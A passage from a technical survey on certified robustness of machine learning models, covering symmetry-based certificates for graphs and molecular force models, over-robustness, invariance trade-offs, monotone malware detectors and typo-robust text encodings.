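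Force prediction is a stronger test because the outputs must rotate too. MD17 contains many spatial arrangements of each of eight molecules. For each molecule, Schuchardt and colleagues trained DimeNet++, a network whose predicted forces rotate with the molecule, on 1,000 arrangements. Its average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. They then smoothed each model with noise of σ = 1 femtometre and bounded how much the forces could change if someone perturbed the atoms by up to 2 femtometres, then moved or rotated the whole molecule. Each certificate held with 99% confidence, and the average bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller than the average test errors.

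These perturbations are very small, since two femtometres is about one fifty-thousandth the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond. Schuchardt and colleagues intend the guarantee for measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, some of which could be far larger. They also tested σ = 10 and σ = 100 femtometres and found that the certifiable distance and the bound on the forces both grow roughly in proportion to σ. At that rate, the bounds at σ = 100 would be about 8 to 50 times the test errors, which is too loose to be very useful.

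More accurate models were not always more robust. SphereNet had lower test errors than SchNet (0.45 to 1.4, compared with 0.51 to 1.89), but its average bounds for perturbations of up to 2 femtometres were higher, ranging from 0.35 to 1.61 across molecules, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet.

### Force models without exact symmetry

Some recent force models don't satisfy the premise of Proposition 2. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained models against exact physical laws. Their "certification" consists of measurements on sample structures, not proofs. In one test, they rotated a cluster of atoms at random and measured how far the predicted energy and forces departed from exact symmetry. The test's score is 1 when there is no departure and falls exponentially as the departure grows.

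Models with built-in rotational symmetry, such as the MACE and GRACE families, mostly scored 1.000. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP families, which learn the symmetry from data, scored close to zero. Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest adding rotated structures to the training data, which may reduce the error but would not prove a bound on it.

A model can also have only part of the task's symmetry. Mirroring a structure mirrors the correct forces on it, but some architectures build in rotational symmetry without mirror symmetry. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 in the rotation test but 0.04 in a test of whether its predicted stresses respect mirror symmetry. If only a model's rotational symmetry is exact, Proposition 2 extends a certificate to rotated structures but not to mirrored ones. The missing symmetry can be restored by reflecting the prediction for the mirror image back and averaging it with the prediction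 for the original structure, which doubles the computation.

An approximately equivariant model can still satisfy the definition, with a larger tolerance. Suppose d_out(f(x′), t⁻¹∘f(t∘x′)) ≤ η for every x′ in the ball and every t. If the ordinary certificate gives a tolerance δ, then by the triangle inequality the new definition holds with tolerance δ + η. For example, if the ordinary bound is 0.10 and the equivariance error is at most 0.05, the force error relative to the original prediction is at most 0.15. As with approximately invariant classifiers, the bound η must be proved.

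### Separate costs for inserting and deleting edges

In a graph, inserting an edge and deleting one may differ greatly in difficulty for an attacker. Someone who controls a few accounts in a social network can easily create new links but may be unable to remove links between other people. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let the user set two costs:

d = c⁺ · (edges inserted) + c⁻ · (edges deleted).

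They do the same for node attributes. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change either count, so Proposition 2 still applies. With unequal costs, the edit distance depends on the direction, as *Graph Edit Distance with General Costs Using Neural Set Divergence* (2024) notes. If inserting an edge costs 4 and deleting one costs 1, an attack that adds an edge has distance 4 measured from the clean graph, but 1 measured from the attacked graph. The distance must therefore be measured from the clean graph to the attacked one.

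The smoothing method of *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) is one way to obtain such certificates. It randomly inserts and deletes edges with different probabilities, and certifies a prediction against a given number of insertions combined with a given number of deletions. This gives an edit distance guarantee if every combination within the budget is certified. For example, if an insertion counts as 4 and a deletion as 1, the largest combinations within a budget of 8 are eight deletions, one insertion with four deletions, and two insertions. Certifying these three covers all smaller ones.

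Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on a graph convolutional network that predicts the topic of each paper in Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,708 papers. The noise deleted each existing edge with probability 0.8 and inserted each missing one with probability 0.001. Even this small insertion rate added thousands of edges, because there are about 3.7 million pairs of papers.

Counting each insertion more heavily against the attacker's budget greatly increased certified accuracy with the budget unchanged, but doing the same for deletions had almost no effect. The heavier weighting reduces the number of changes the attacker can make without making the network more robust. The comparison therefore shows that insertions limit the certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that insertions are much more effective at changing predictions, which agrees with earlier attack experiments. The choice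 of noise probably explains part of the difference, because a classifier that works when four fifths of the edges are missing will tolerate further deletions well.

Methods without random noise avoid this complication. Schuchardt and colleagues extended five such certificates to unequal costs, mostly by solving knapsack problems. Each possible change has a cost and a bound on how much it can reduce the margin, and solving the problem finds the most harmful selection within the budget. They tested Zügner and Günnemann's method with changes to node attributes in Citeseer, another citation network. At an edit distance of 25, raising the insertion cost from 1 to 4 increased certified accuracy from 6.6% to 23.4%, while raising the deletion cost had no noticeable effect.

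The pattern does not hold for all tasks. On PROTEINS, where a network classifies whole graphs instead of single nodes, certified accuracy at one budget was 61.2% when deletions cost 4 and insertions cost 1, but 55.6% with the costs reversed. A loose certificate can also hide the effect of these costs. On Cora-ML, interval bound propagation certified edit distances of at most 10, while the method of Zügner and Günnemann certified more than 50. Changing either cost alone made no noticeable difference to the results of interval bound propagation.

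### Other distances between graphs

Edit distance still weights all insertions equally and all deletions equally. Osselin, Kenlay and Dong (2023), in *Structure-Aware Robustness Certificates for Graph Classification*, criticize certificates that count only how many node pairs change. Deleting one edge turns a ring of ten nodes into a chain, but it changes very little in a graph where all ten nodes are connected to each other.

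Jin, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats*, use a measure that reflects this. It compares two graphs by matching their nodes so that the distances between nodes in one graph agree as closely as possible with those in the other. They define the distance between two nodes as the electrical resistance between them when every edge is a one-ohm resistor. When the ring loses an edge, the resistance between that edge's ends rises from 0.9 to 9 ohms. In the fully connected graph, it rises only from 0.20 to 0.25 ohms.

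The best matching is too hard to compute, so Jin and colleagues use a simpler lower bound on the measure. Every graph the attacker could use also meets the simplified limit, so a proof for all graphs within that limit covers the attacker's graphs. They applied this to graph convolutional networks and could prove a large share of the graphs either robust or vulnerable. The attacker must also stay within ordinary limits on changed edges, so the new measure shrinks the set to be certified rather than enlarging it. If the classifier is invariant, Proposition 2 adds all renumbered copies to the set without further computation.

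Schuchardt and colleagues point out that simplifying the distance in this way can weaken the guarantee, whereas an equivariant model avoids computing the distance. This works when the underlying distance d is easy to handle, as edge counts are. It does not simplify the computation for a measure like that of Jin and colleagues, which already involves a search over matchings.

Other researchers choose a distance that suits the network. A message-passing network updates each node's features from those of its neighbours, so after a few layers a node's features depend only on the tree of its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. The tree mover's distance, which *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses, compares two graphs by pairing up these trees so that the total difference between paired trees is as small as possible. *Learning Graded Sparse Mechanisms*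 (2026) lists it among several distances under which message-passing networks are Lipschitz, including a recent one for graphs of every size, sparse or dense.

Given a Lipschitz constant for such a distance, the certified radius is, as usual, the margin divided by a multiple of the constant. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (2024) derives such constants from the number of layers and the Lipschitz constants of the update functions. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) also computes a Lipschitz constant for graph convolutional networks, but combines it with Markov's inequality, which limits how often large changes occur without ruling them out. The result is therefore not a certificate in the sense used here.

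A distance based on these trees can also be zero for graphs that differ. Every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six nodes and in a pair of separate triangles. If all nodes have the same attributes, their trees are identical at every depth, so the tree mover's distance between the two graphs is zero. The edit distance is four, since turning one into the other takes two edge deletions and two insertions. A certificate for either graph based on the tree mover's distance always covers the other as well, even if the task is to decide whether a graph is connected.

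## When the network ignores differences that matter

Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits ignores all rotations. It correctly labels a picture of a 6, and someone certifies that label for every picture within distance r. A half turn makes the 6 a 9. By the orbit argument, the classifier must also label the turned picture, and every picture within r of it, as a 6. Both premises hold and the proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong label for the turned picture.

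More training can't teach a rotation-invariant classifier to tell a 6 from the same 6 turned upside down. Suppose a balanced test set of the ten digits in which every 9 is one of the 6s turned upside down. The classifier gets at least one picture in each pair wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 90%. Real 6s and 9s differ a little, for example in how straight the tail is, so the actual loss would be smaller. Certified accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it only checks whether the label of the clean picture is right. The 6 counts as certified at every angle, including upside down, where it has become a 9.

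### Constant and correct

If a certified region around x contains an x′ whose correct label y(x′) differs from y(x), then f must be wrong at x or at x′, so the certificate also proves that the classifier makes a mistake. A constant prediction is desirable only for inputs with the same correct label as x.

An enlarged certified region can contain inputs with a different correct label, either because the original ball is too large or because the group contains a transformation that changes the label. If every t in the group preserves the correct label, so that y(t∘Z) = y(Z), extending the certificate to orbits adds inputs with a different label only if the ball already contained one. This is why Schuchardt and colleagues define robustness by the symmetries of the task instead of those of the model.

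Choosing the ball is harder. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. In the familiar kind, a change to the input alters the model's label but not the correct one. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input that has been changed so that it belongs to another class, but that the model still gives its original label. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that moves an input x into another class. A model that is robust beyond ε* must have invariance-based examples, but one that is robust only up to ε* may still fail on larger changes that leave the correct label alone, such as slightly brightening the whole picture.

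A distance that always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would avoid this dilemma. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it and one labelled example per class could classify every input perfectly by picking the nearest example. The action-induced distance removes only the part of the mismatch that comes from known symmetries.

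### Pictures that people relabel

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed how much a trained network can ignore. They built an image classifier that is invertible up to its last step, so its outputs together determine the picture. The first 1,000 outputs are the class scores for ImageNet, and the classifier discards the others. They combined the class scores from one picture with the discarded outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

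The network's error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of standard networks of the time, and gradient descent produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary network. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence. But they did not limit the size of their changes, so the changed pictures may lie outside any region that someone would certify.

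In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found invariance-based examples inside the usual balls and reported that networks trained to be robust there are more vulnerable to them than ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues then tested this with human labels on MNIST. To alter digits automatically, they slightly shifted and rotated pictures of other digits to match the original as closely as possible, then used the remaining difference to change the original. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

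When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of the digits and the manual edits on 88%. With a limit of 0.3, they succeeded on 21% and 26%. A limit of 0.4 is very large, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

One published defence had a proof that its test accuracy was at least 87% for all changes of up to 0.4. The model kept the original label on 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with the people on only 63% of them. It agreed with them on 12% of the digits edited by hand. The proof was correct, but it covered many pictures that people no longer assign to the original class.

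Five other robust models agreed with the new human labels on 8% to 27% of the successful automatic examples at 0.4, compared with 51% for an ordinary network. Models trained against larger changes agreed less often. Ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal this, because the dataset contains only neat, centred digits. In such data, even the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel can't remove that clue.

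Training with small rotations and shifts made the robust models agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did. Making a model invariant to changes that don't matter can therefore make it less invariant to changes that matter, probably because the model has fewer accidental clues to rely on.

Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other image task had models that were robust to such large changes. In their example with photographs, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible. Certified radii on ImageNet are still around 1, so a ball of that size is unlikely to contain such a replacement. But an orbit can extend far outside the ball, so a badly chosen group can add inputs to the certified region whose correct label differs from the certified one, however small the ball is.

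### Over-robust predictions on graphs

It is much harder to see whether a change to a graph alters the correct answer. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) avoided human judgement by generating graphs from a known random process, so they could compute the most likely class of every node. Each training graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. A node has about four neighbours on average, three of them from its own class. It also has a list of attributes that gives some evidence of its class. In one setting, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time from the attributes alone and 91.7% when it also uses the edges.

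In that setting, connecting a node to one node of the other class changes the most likely label for 9.1% of test nodes. Two such edges change it for 25.7%, three for 46.8% and four for 66.6%. For nearly half the nodes, a certificate that covers the correct label against any three edge changes would therefore include a graph on which that label is no longer the most likely one. These shares are lower bounds because they come from only one way of adding edges.

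A model is over-robust at a node if its prediction is right on the original graph and stays the same after a change that alters the best possible classifier's answer. Over-robustness is measured as the share of a model's apparent robustness that disappears when only changes that preserve the best classifier's answer are counted. In an experiment with less informative attributes and a limit on changes equal to the node's number of neighbours, this share was 30.3% for a standard graph convolutional network. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges, reduced it to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

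These figures come from a deliberately weak attack, which is good at finding over-robust predictions because it rarely changes the model's prediction before the correct answer changes. Under Nettack, a much stronger attack, the share for the same network was 11.4%. A model that ignores edges is perfectly robust to edge changes, so it sets the upper limit on over-robustness for such a weak attack. All the graph networks came close to that limit.

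On the citation network Cora-ML, more than half of the predictions for nodes with a single neighbour stayed the same after more than ten edge changes. This suggests over-robustness on real data too, but doesn't measure it directly, because the best possible classifier for this data is unknown.

Gosch and colleagues also prove that robustness need not reduce accuracy when classifying a newly added node, as long as robustness doesn't require the classifier to keep its answer when a change alters the best answer. The best possible classifier then has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both are defined by comparison with its answers. A practical network may still be unable to represent that classifier.

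Renumbering the nodes never changes the correct labels in these graphs, so the fault comes entirely from the number of edge changes allowed. Extending such a certificate to renumbered graphs is legitimate, but if the certificate guarantees a wrong prediction for a graph, the extended certificate guarantees the same error for every numbering of that graph.

### An invariance that training overlearned

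For graph algorithms, we can prove which edits change the answer. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) studies networks that find the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all vertices at the lowest total weight. If all weights differ, the tree excludes an edge exactly when that edge is the heaviest on some cycle.

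For example, in a triangle whose edges AB, BC and AC have weights 1, 2 and 3, AC is the heaviest edge on the only cycle, so the minimum spanning tree consists of AB and BC. Attaching another graph to the triangle through a single edge creates no new cycle through the old edges, so their labels can't change. But attaching a light edge DE through two connections, B–D and C–E, each with a weight below 1, creates the cycle B–D–E–C. BC is the heaviest edge on that cycle, so it must leave the tree.

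Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer to ignore a second graph attached through a single edge, using seven variants of the training objective. They then tested it with two edits that change the correct answer: attaching the second graph through two edges, and reducing a weight inside the original graph. The original and attached graphs had 16 vertices each. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last two columns show how often the prediction for an edge changed when its correct label did.

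| Training and use | Changed a label that should stay | Responded to a two-edge attachment | Responded to a reduced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Invariance training | 0.52–2.02% | 66.0–79.0% | 99.5–99.6% |
| Standard training, run block by block | 0.00% | 98.1% | 99.5% |

Invariance training made the network more stable and hardly changed its accuracy on unedited graphs, but the network also learned to ignore attached material that mattered. A tester who used only the reduced weights would have missed this, because the share of graphs on which the network both ignored a harmless attachment and handled a reduced weight correctly rose from 97.0% to 98.9% for several variants.

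The training objectives included no example in which attached material changed the answer, so the network could easily satisfy them by ignoring all of it. Accuracy also fell on graphs with 64 vertices, four times the training size, so the harm was visible there without a special test.

The method in the last row of the table runs the network separately on each block of the graph. A block is a part that stays connected when any single vertex is removed, and every cycle lies within one block. This prevents new material attached by a single edge from affecting the original edges. Attaching it by two edges creates a cycle that joins old and new material in one block, so the network receives the new material exactly when it can matter. Small rounding differences in the scores remained but changed no labels.

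This needed no retraining, and it shows that the task doesn't force a choice between stability and responsiveness. However, applying it to the networks with invariance training recovered only part of what they had lost. For one variant, the response to two-edge attachments rose from 68.9% to 73.4%.

The two answer-changing edits differ in more than whether they attach something. The two-edge attachments also use unusually light connecting edges, so Dong and Qin don't claim to know which difference hid the loss. Splitting a graph into blocks works only because the algorithm uses the blocks to solve this problem, and most tasks have no such decomposition.

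### Invariance and small perturbations

A separate criticism is that invariance makes a network easier to fool with small perturbations, even when the symmetry is right for the task. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) describe a simple mechanism in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. In their example, two pictures with d pixels are 0 everywhere except at one pixel, which is +1 in the first picture and −1 in the second. A linear classifier can separate them with a margin of 2, so each is at distance 1 from the boundary.

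If a linear classifier must ignore shifts that wrap around at the edges, it has to put every shifted copy of a picture on the same side of the boundary. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Averaged over all shifts, this sum depends only on the picture's mean brightness, so the classifier can use only mean brightness to separate the two classes. The margin shrinks to 2/√d. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each dot is only 1/28, or about 0.04, from the boundary.

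Invariance causes only part of this loss, and the rest comes from the linear boundary. A classifier that compares the brightest pixel with the darkest and reports whichever is further from zero also ignores shifts, but fooling it takes a change of at least 0.71, however large the picture is. The smallest change that fools it halves the bright dot and adds an equally strong dark one elsewhere. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both pictures, because shifted copies of the two can be √2 apart. Invariance therefore reduces the best possible radius here from 1 to 0.71.

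Training may still find that linear boundary. Singla and colleagues prove that it does for an infinitely wide, two-layer convolutional network trained on these two pictures. In their experiments, a real network was about as fragile as the theory predicts. They also trained networks on MNIST that differed only in the amount of padding at the edges. As padding increased, the share of predictions unchanged by a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness to small perturbations fell. This is stronger evidence than their comparison of well-known ImageNet networks, which differ in many ways besides shift invariance.

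Shift invariance can make a network less robust or more robust, depending on the dataset. On one artificial dataset of random vectors, the average perturbation needed to fool a network was 0.113 for an ordinary fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. On another dataset, made of sine and cosine waves, it was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the shift-invariant one. Shifting a random vector produces vectors in many new directions, which leaves less room between the classes, whereas shifting a wave only produces a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency.

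In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues report a trade-off between robustness to small pixel changes and stability under rotations and shifts in general. When they trained image networks on larger random rotations, the predictions became more stable under rotation but less robust to small pixel changes. Adversarial training against larger pixel changes had the opposite effect. They also prove a trade-off for an artificial task in which one feature agrees with the label with probability p, while many weak features are accurate together but easy to perturb. For p = 0.9, a classifier that is right on 95% of randomly transformed inputs can be right on at most about 89% of adversarially perturbed ones. Training on gradually harder inputs, each transformed and then perturbed, gave a better balance but did not remove the trade-off.

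Schuchardt and Günnemann object that two empirical studies of this trade-off used data augmentation instead of testing models that are invariant by design. The objection also applies to the rotation experiments of Kamath and colleagues, whose networks had equivariant layers but still needed augmentation to become nearly invariant. It doesn't undermine the results of Singla and colleagues, because some of their convolutional networks are exactly shift-invariant by construction.

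More recent experiments with built-in symmetry have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues measured large gains in robustness for fully rotation-equivariant networks, which contradicts a general rule that invariance weakens robustness. But the partly equivariant design that best withstood attacks on clean photographs was among the designs that did worse than an ordinary network on corrupted ones. The effect seems to depend on the data, the architecture and the decision boundary the network learns.

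An orbit-based certificate is valid in either case, because it certifies whatever robustness the invariant model has. But if invariance lowers the winning probability p from 0.9 to 0.8 at σ = 0.5, the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.42. A user who faces only small perturbations might be better off without the invariance, while one who also faces rotations would probably still want it.

### Choosing and testing the invariance

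The safest choice is a group of transformations known to leave the correct label unchanged. Shifts are suitable for handwritten digits if the whole digit stays in the picture, but half turns are not. The choice has to come from knowledge of the task, since a dataset of upright digits doesn't show how an upside-down 6 should be labeled.

If a digit classifier is exactly invariant to small rotations on every input, it is also invariant to large ones. If a turn of 10 degrees never changes its output, then 18 of them in a row don't either, and they add up to a half turn, which makes a 6 look like a 9. The alternative is to give up premise 2 and prove robustness for a limited range of angles around each clean picture. Super-DeepG does this for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and a 6 remains a 6 within that range.

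The data can also reveal an unsuitable group or radius before training. If two inputs have different correct labels, an invariant classifier can be right about both only if their certified regions don't overlap. For a group that preserves distances, their common radius can therefore be at most half the action-induced distance between them. That distance is zero for a 6 and its upside-down copy labelled 9. Computing this bound for pairs of examples with different labels gives an upper limit on any sensible radius. But a large limit doesn't prove that the region is safe, because the dataset may lack the critical inputs, as MNIST lacked the altered digits that people relabelled.

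Dong and Qin recommend testing the trained model with edits that provably change the answer and have the same form as those it learned to ignore. If training used attachments through one edge, the test should include attachments through two edges. For a digit classifier trained to tolerate small rotations, a comparable test would turn clearly written 6s upside down and count how often the predicted label changes to 9.

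## Program edits and misspellings, which do not form a group

The orbit argument relies on the transformations forming a group, which means they can be combined freely and undone. Many attackers' edits don't fit this description. Someone disguising a malicious program can easily add code to it but can seldom remove the code that does the damage. Typing errors can be undone, but enough of them turn any word into any other. In both cases, a certificate can still cover very large sets of inputs if another premise replaces group invariance.

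### Edits that only add

A static malware detector judges a program from its file, without running it. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) limit the kinds of edit an attacker can make, rather than the size of the change. They point out that a size limit makes little sense here, because victims don't look at the file and heavily padded malware still works. P ≤ P′ means that the permitted edits can turn program P into P′. This ordering is reflexive, since making no edit leaves P as it is, and transitive, since one edit can follow another. It need not be symmetric, because attackers who can only add content may be able to turn P into P′ but not P′ back into P.

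The detector computes a list of features φ(P), such as the number of imported library functions, and a score f(φ(P)). It calls the program malicious if the score is at least a threshold τ. Gimenez and colleagues call the detector robust if no permitted edit turns a malicious verdict into a benign one:

if P ≤ P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, then f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Their Proposition 1 gives two conditions that together guarantee this:

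1. Permitted edits never lower a feature, so P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every entry.
2. The detector is monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score.

The proof is the chain f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ. A single run of the detector on P therefore certifies the verdict "malicious" for every program reachable from P, regardless of the number of edits. Suppose the score is the number of imported functions plus three times the number of sections in the file, and the threshold is 25. A program with 12 imports and 5 sections scores 27. Adding a thousand harmless imports raises the score to 1,027, so the verdict stays the same.

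The verdict "benign" has no such guarantee. A program with 6 imports and 5 sections scores 21, and adding four imports changes its verdict to "malicious". This asymmetry suits the task, because attackers want malware to pass as harmless and have little reason to make harmless programs look malicious. A harmless program that acquires malicious code should also get a new verdict.

If every edit can be undone, P ≤ P′ implies P′ ≤ P. The score then can't fall in either direction, so it must be the same for both programs, and monotonicity becomes invariance.

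Many common features fail the first condition. If 30 of a program's 100 text strings look suspicious, adding 900 ordinary strings lowers the suspicious share from 30% to 3%, although the count is still 30. Gimenez and colleagues therefore advise against histograms, which record proportions.

### Why every robust detector has this form

Proposition 2, a converse, states that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably processed features. The proof ranks programs by score and assumes that permitted edits can't lower the score of a robust detector. However, the definition of robustness concerns only whether an edit lowers a score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector may still be robust if an edit lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6.

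Using the detector's verdict instead of its score repairs the argument. The single new feature is 1 if the detector calls the program malicious and 0 otherwise. If the detector is robust, no permitted edit lowers this feature, and the verdict is a monotone function of it. Restricting the search to monotone detectors on features that no permitted edit can lower therefore excludes no robust detector. But the proposition doesn't help anyone find good features, because constructing this one requires already having a robust detector.

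### Learning which edits to expect

Gimenez and colleagues' second detector, ERDALT, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx. The count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so neither count is safe alone, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT has a linear layer L, which can form such sums, followed by a monotone network. If an edit in the examples changes the features by δ, training penalizes L whenever L(δ) has a negative entry.

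Proposition 3 states that ERDALT is robust if the possible changes δ form a finite set that is known during training. A series of edits changes the features by δ₁ + δ₂ + …, and because L is linear, the output of L changes by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + …. If none of these terms has a negative entry, no entry of the input to the monotone network can decrease.

In practice, ERDALT is robust only to the edits it was trained on and to edits whose effects are sums of those edits' effects. If an attacker replaces CreateFile with a third function that does the same job, the learned sum drops by one and the score may fall. The set of possible changes may also not be finite. Adding the same 100 strings changes the proportions in a small program much more than in a large one, and ERDALT was tested on EMBER, a standard feature set that includes histograms. A training penalty discourages negative entries but does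 not rule them out.

The table compares ERDALT with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. AUC is the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the share of 200 detected malware samples that were still detected under all eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
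|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary trees | EMBER, several thousand | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone trees | EMBER, several thousand | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER, several thousand | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Only the monotone trees on hand-chosen features meet both conditions of Proposition 1, and they had by far the lowest AUC. On EMBER, a monotone detector was no harder to evade than an ordinary one, because attackers could still lower its features. ERDALT detected malware about as well as the monotone trees on EMBER and resisted far more attacks, but attackers still evaded it with eight of the 200 samples. A simpler method kept only the features that none of the 1,033 example attacks had lowered. Monotone trees on those features had an AUC of 86.7% and withstood every attack, but their guarantee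 is also limited to known edits.

### The cost in detection

Monotone malware detection is older than these propositions. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through the features of an existing Windows detector and kept those that attackers could easily change in at most one direction. They had to adjust some features. For example, attackers can easily strip a trusted company's digital signature from a file but can't easily obtain one, so the signature feature is 1 when the signature is missing.

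At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotone detector found 61.9% of new malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector with all the features. The difference of about 13 points reflects both the loss of features and the monotonicity constraint. Incer and colleagues recovered most of it with a hybrid that raises an alarm if either detector does. One version found 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, including 56% that its monotone detector caught and that no permitted edit could hide.

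Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, citing this research, and runs them alongside ordinary models. The monotone models detect less malware overall, but one blocks malware that other models miss on an average of 200,000 devices a month. They ignore signatures because, as Microsoft describes, some malware has valid ones, including some that attackers obtained by impersonating registered businesses. Incer and colleagues had counted only signers from a list they checked by hand, but the example shows how much a certificate depends on correctly judging what attackers can do.

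The monotonicity also needs a proof. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) restricted a malware network's weights to non-negative values so that adding content to a file could not lower its score. But the network first turns each byte into a learned vector, and *Mal2GCN* (2021) found that this step keeps the network from being monotone even with non-negative weights. Attackers could still evade it by appending bytes.

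*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduces this drawback for Android apps. Its detector, MalSets, treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. It turns each string into a vector and keeps the largest value of each entry over all strings, as PointNet does with points. Adding a string cannot lower these maxima, and the final score is a weighted sum of them with non-negative weights, so it cannot lower the score either. The part that turns strings into vectors needs no constraint.

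Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. MalSets scored 38.4, against 48.1 for the same design without the constraint and 23.9 for monotone trees. They also tested an attacker who knew the models and could transplant up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps. This attacker could disguise 96.5% of the malware that the unconstrained version had detected, but none of the malware that MalSets had detected. When the detectors were retrained each month on attacked samples, the unconstrained version recovered to 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how far the attacker pushed each sample, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

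Some of a monotone detector's errors are unavoidable, because it can't flag a malicious app without also flagging every harmless app that has all the same features and more. According to Herzog and colleagues, this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it reads every string.

A less strict property than invariance may reduce accuracy less. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) limits how far the score can fall when an attacker changes features that are easy to change. If the limit is 1, a program that scores 3 above the threshold stays flagged however the attacker changes those features. The features can still help classify borderline programs.

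None of the monotone detectors protects against the removal of malicious features, which Herzog and colleagues consider an open problem. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) covers some deletions by verifying that removing content from any two main branches of a malicious PDF can't make it look benign. Randomized smoothing can also handle removals, but its certificates cover only edits of limited size. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes several detectors that use smoothing.

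### One code for many spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) certifies text classifiers against typing errors. An attacker may make one error in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under these rules, and a typical film review has about 10^97.

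The RobEn method replaces each word with a code before passing it to the classifier. Ideally, a word and all its misspellings would share one code, just as all members of an orbit share a canonical pose. This is difficult because different words can have misspellings in common, while different orbits never overlap. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". If every two words with a common misspelling get the same code, then "at" and "about" also get the same code, even though they have no misspelling in common. Long chains of such overlaps give many unrelated words the same code.

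Jones and colleagues therefore group the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters, each with its own code, and balance stability against fidelity. Stability means that a word's misspellings lead to few different codes, and fidelity means that frequent words keep separate codes. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, so "aet" gets the code for "at". If "abet" has a code of its own, an attacker can change it to the code for "at" by misspelling the word as "aet".

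The program then lists every sequence of codes that the attacker can produce and runs the classifier on each. If three words in a sentence can each take two codes, there are 2³ = 8 sequences to check. If all of them get the same label, that label is certified for every permitted misspelling of the sentence. For 66% of the film reviews, all permitted misspellings produced the same sequence. Only 0.009% of the test examples had more than 10,000 sequences, and Jones and colleagues counted those as failures.

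The table gives averages over six language tasks with BERT, a language model widely used at the time. The attack column comes from a limited search for harmful misspellings, so true worst-case accuracy is at most the value shown. Only the clustered systems allow an exact check of worst-case accuracy.

| System | No errors | Under attack | Every permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computable |
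| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computable |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computable |
| RobEn, all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
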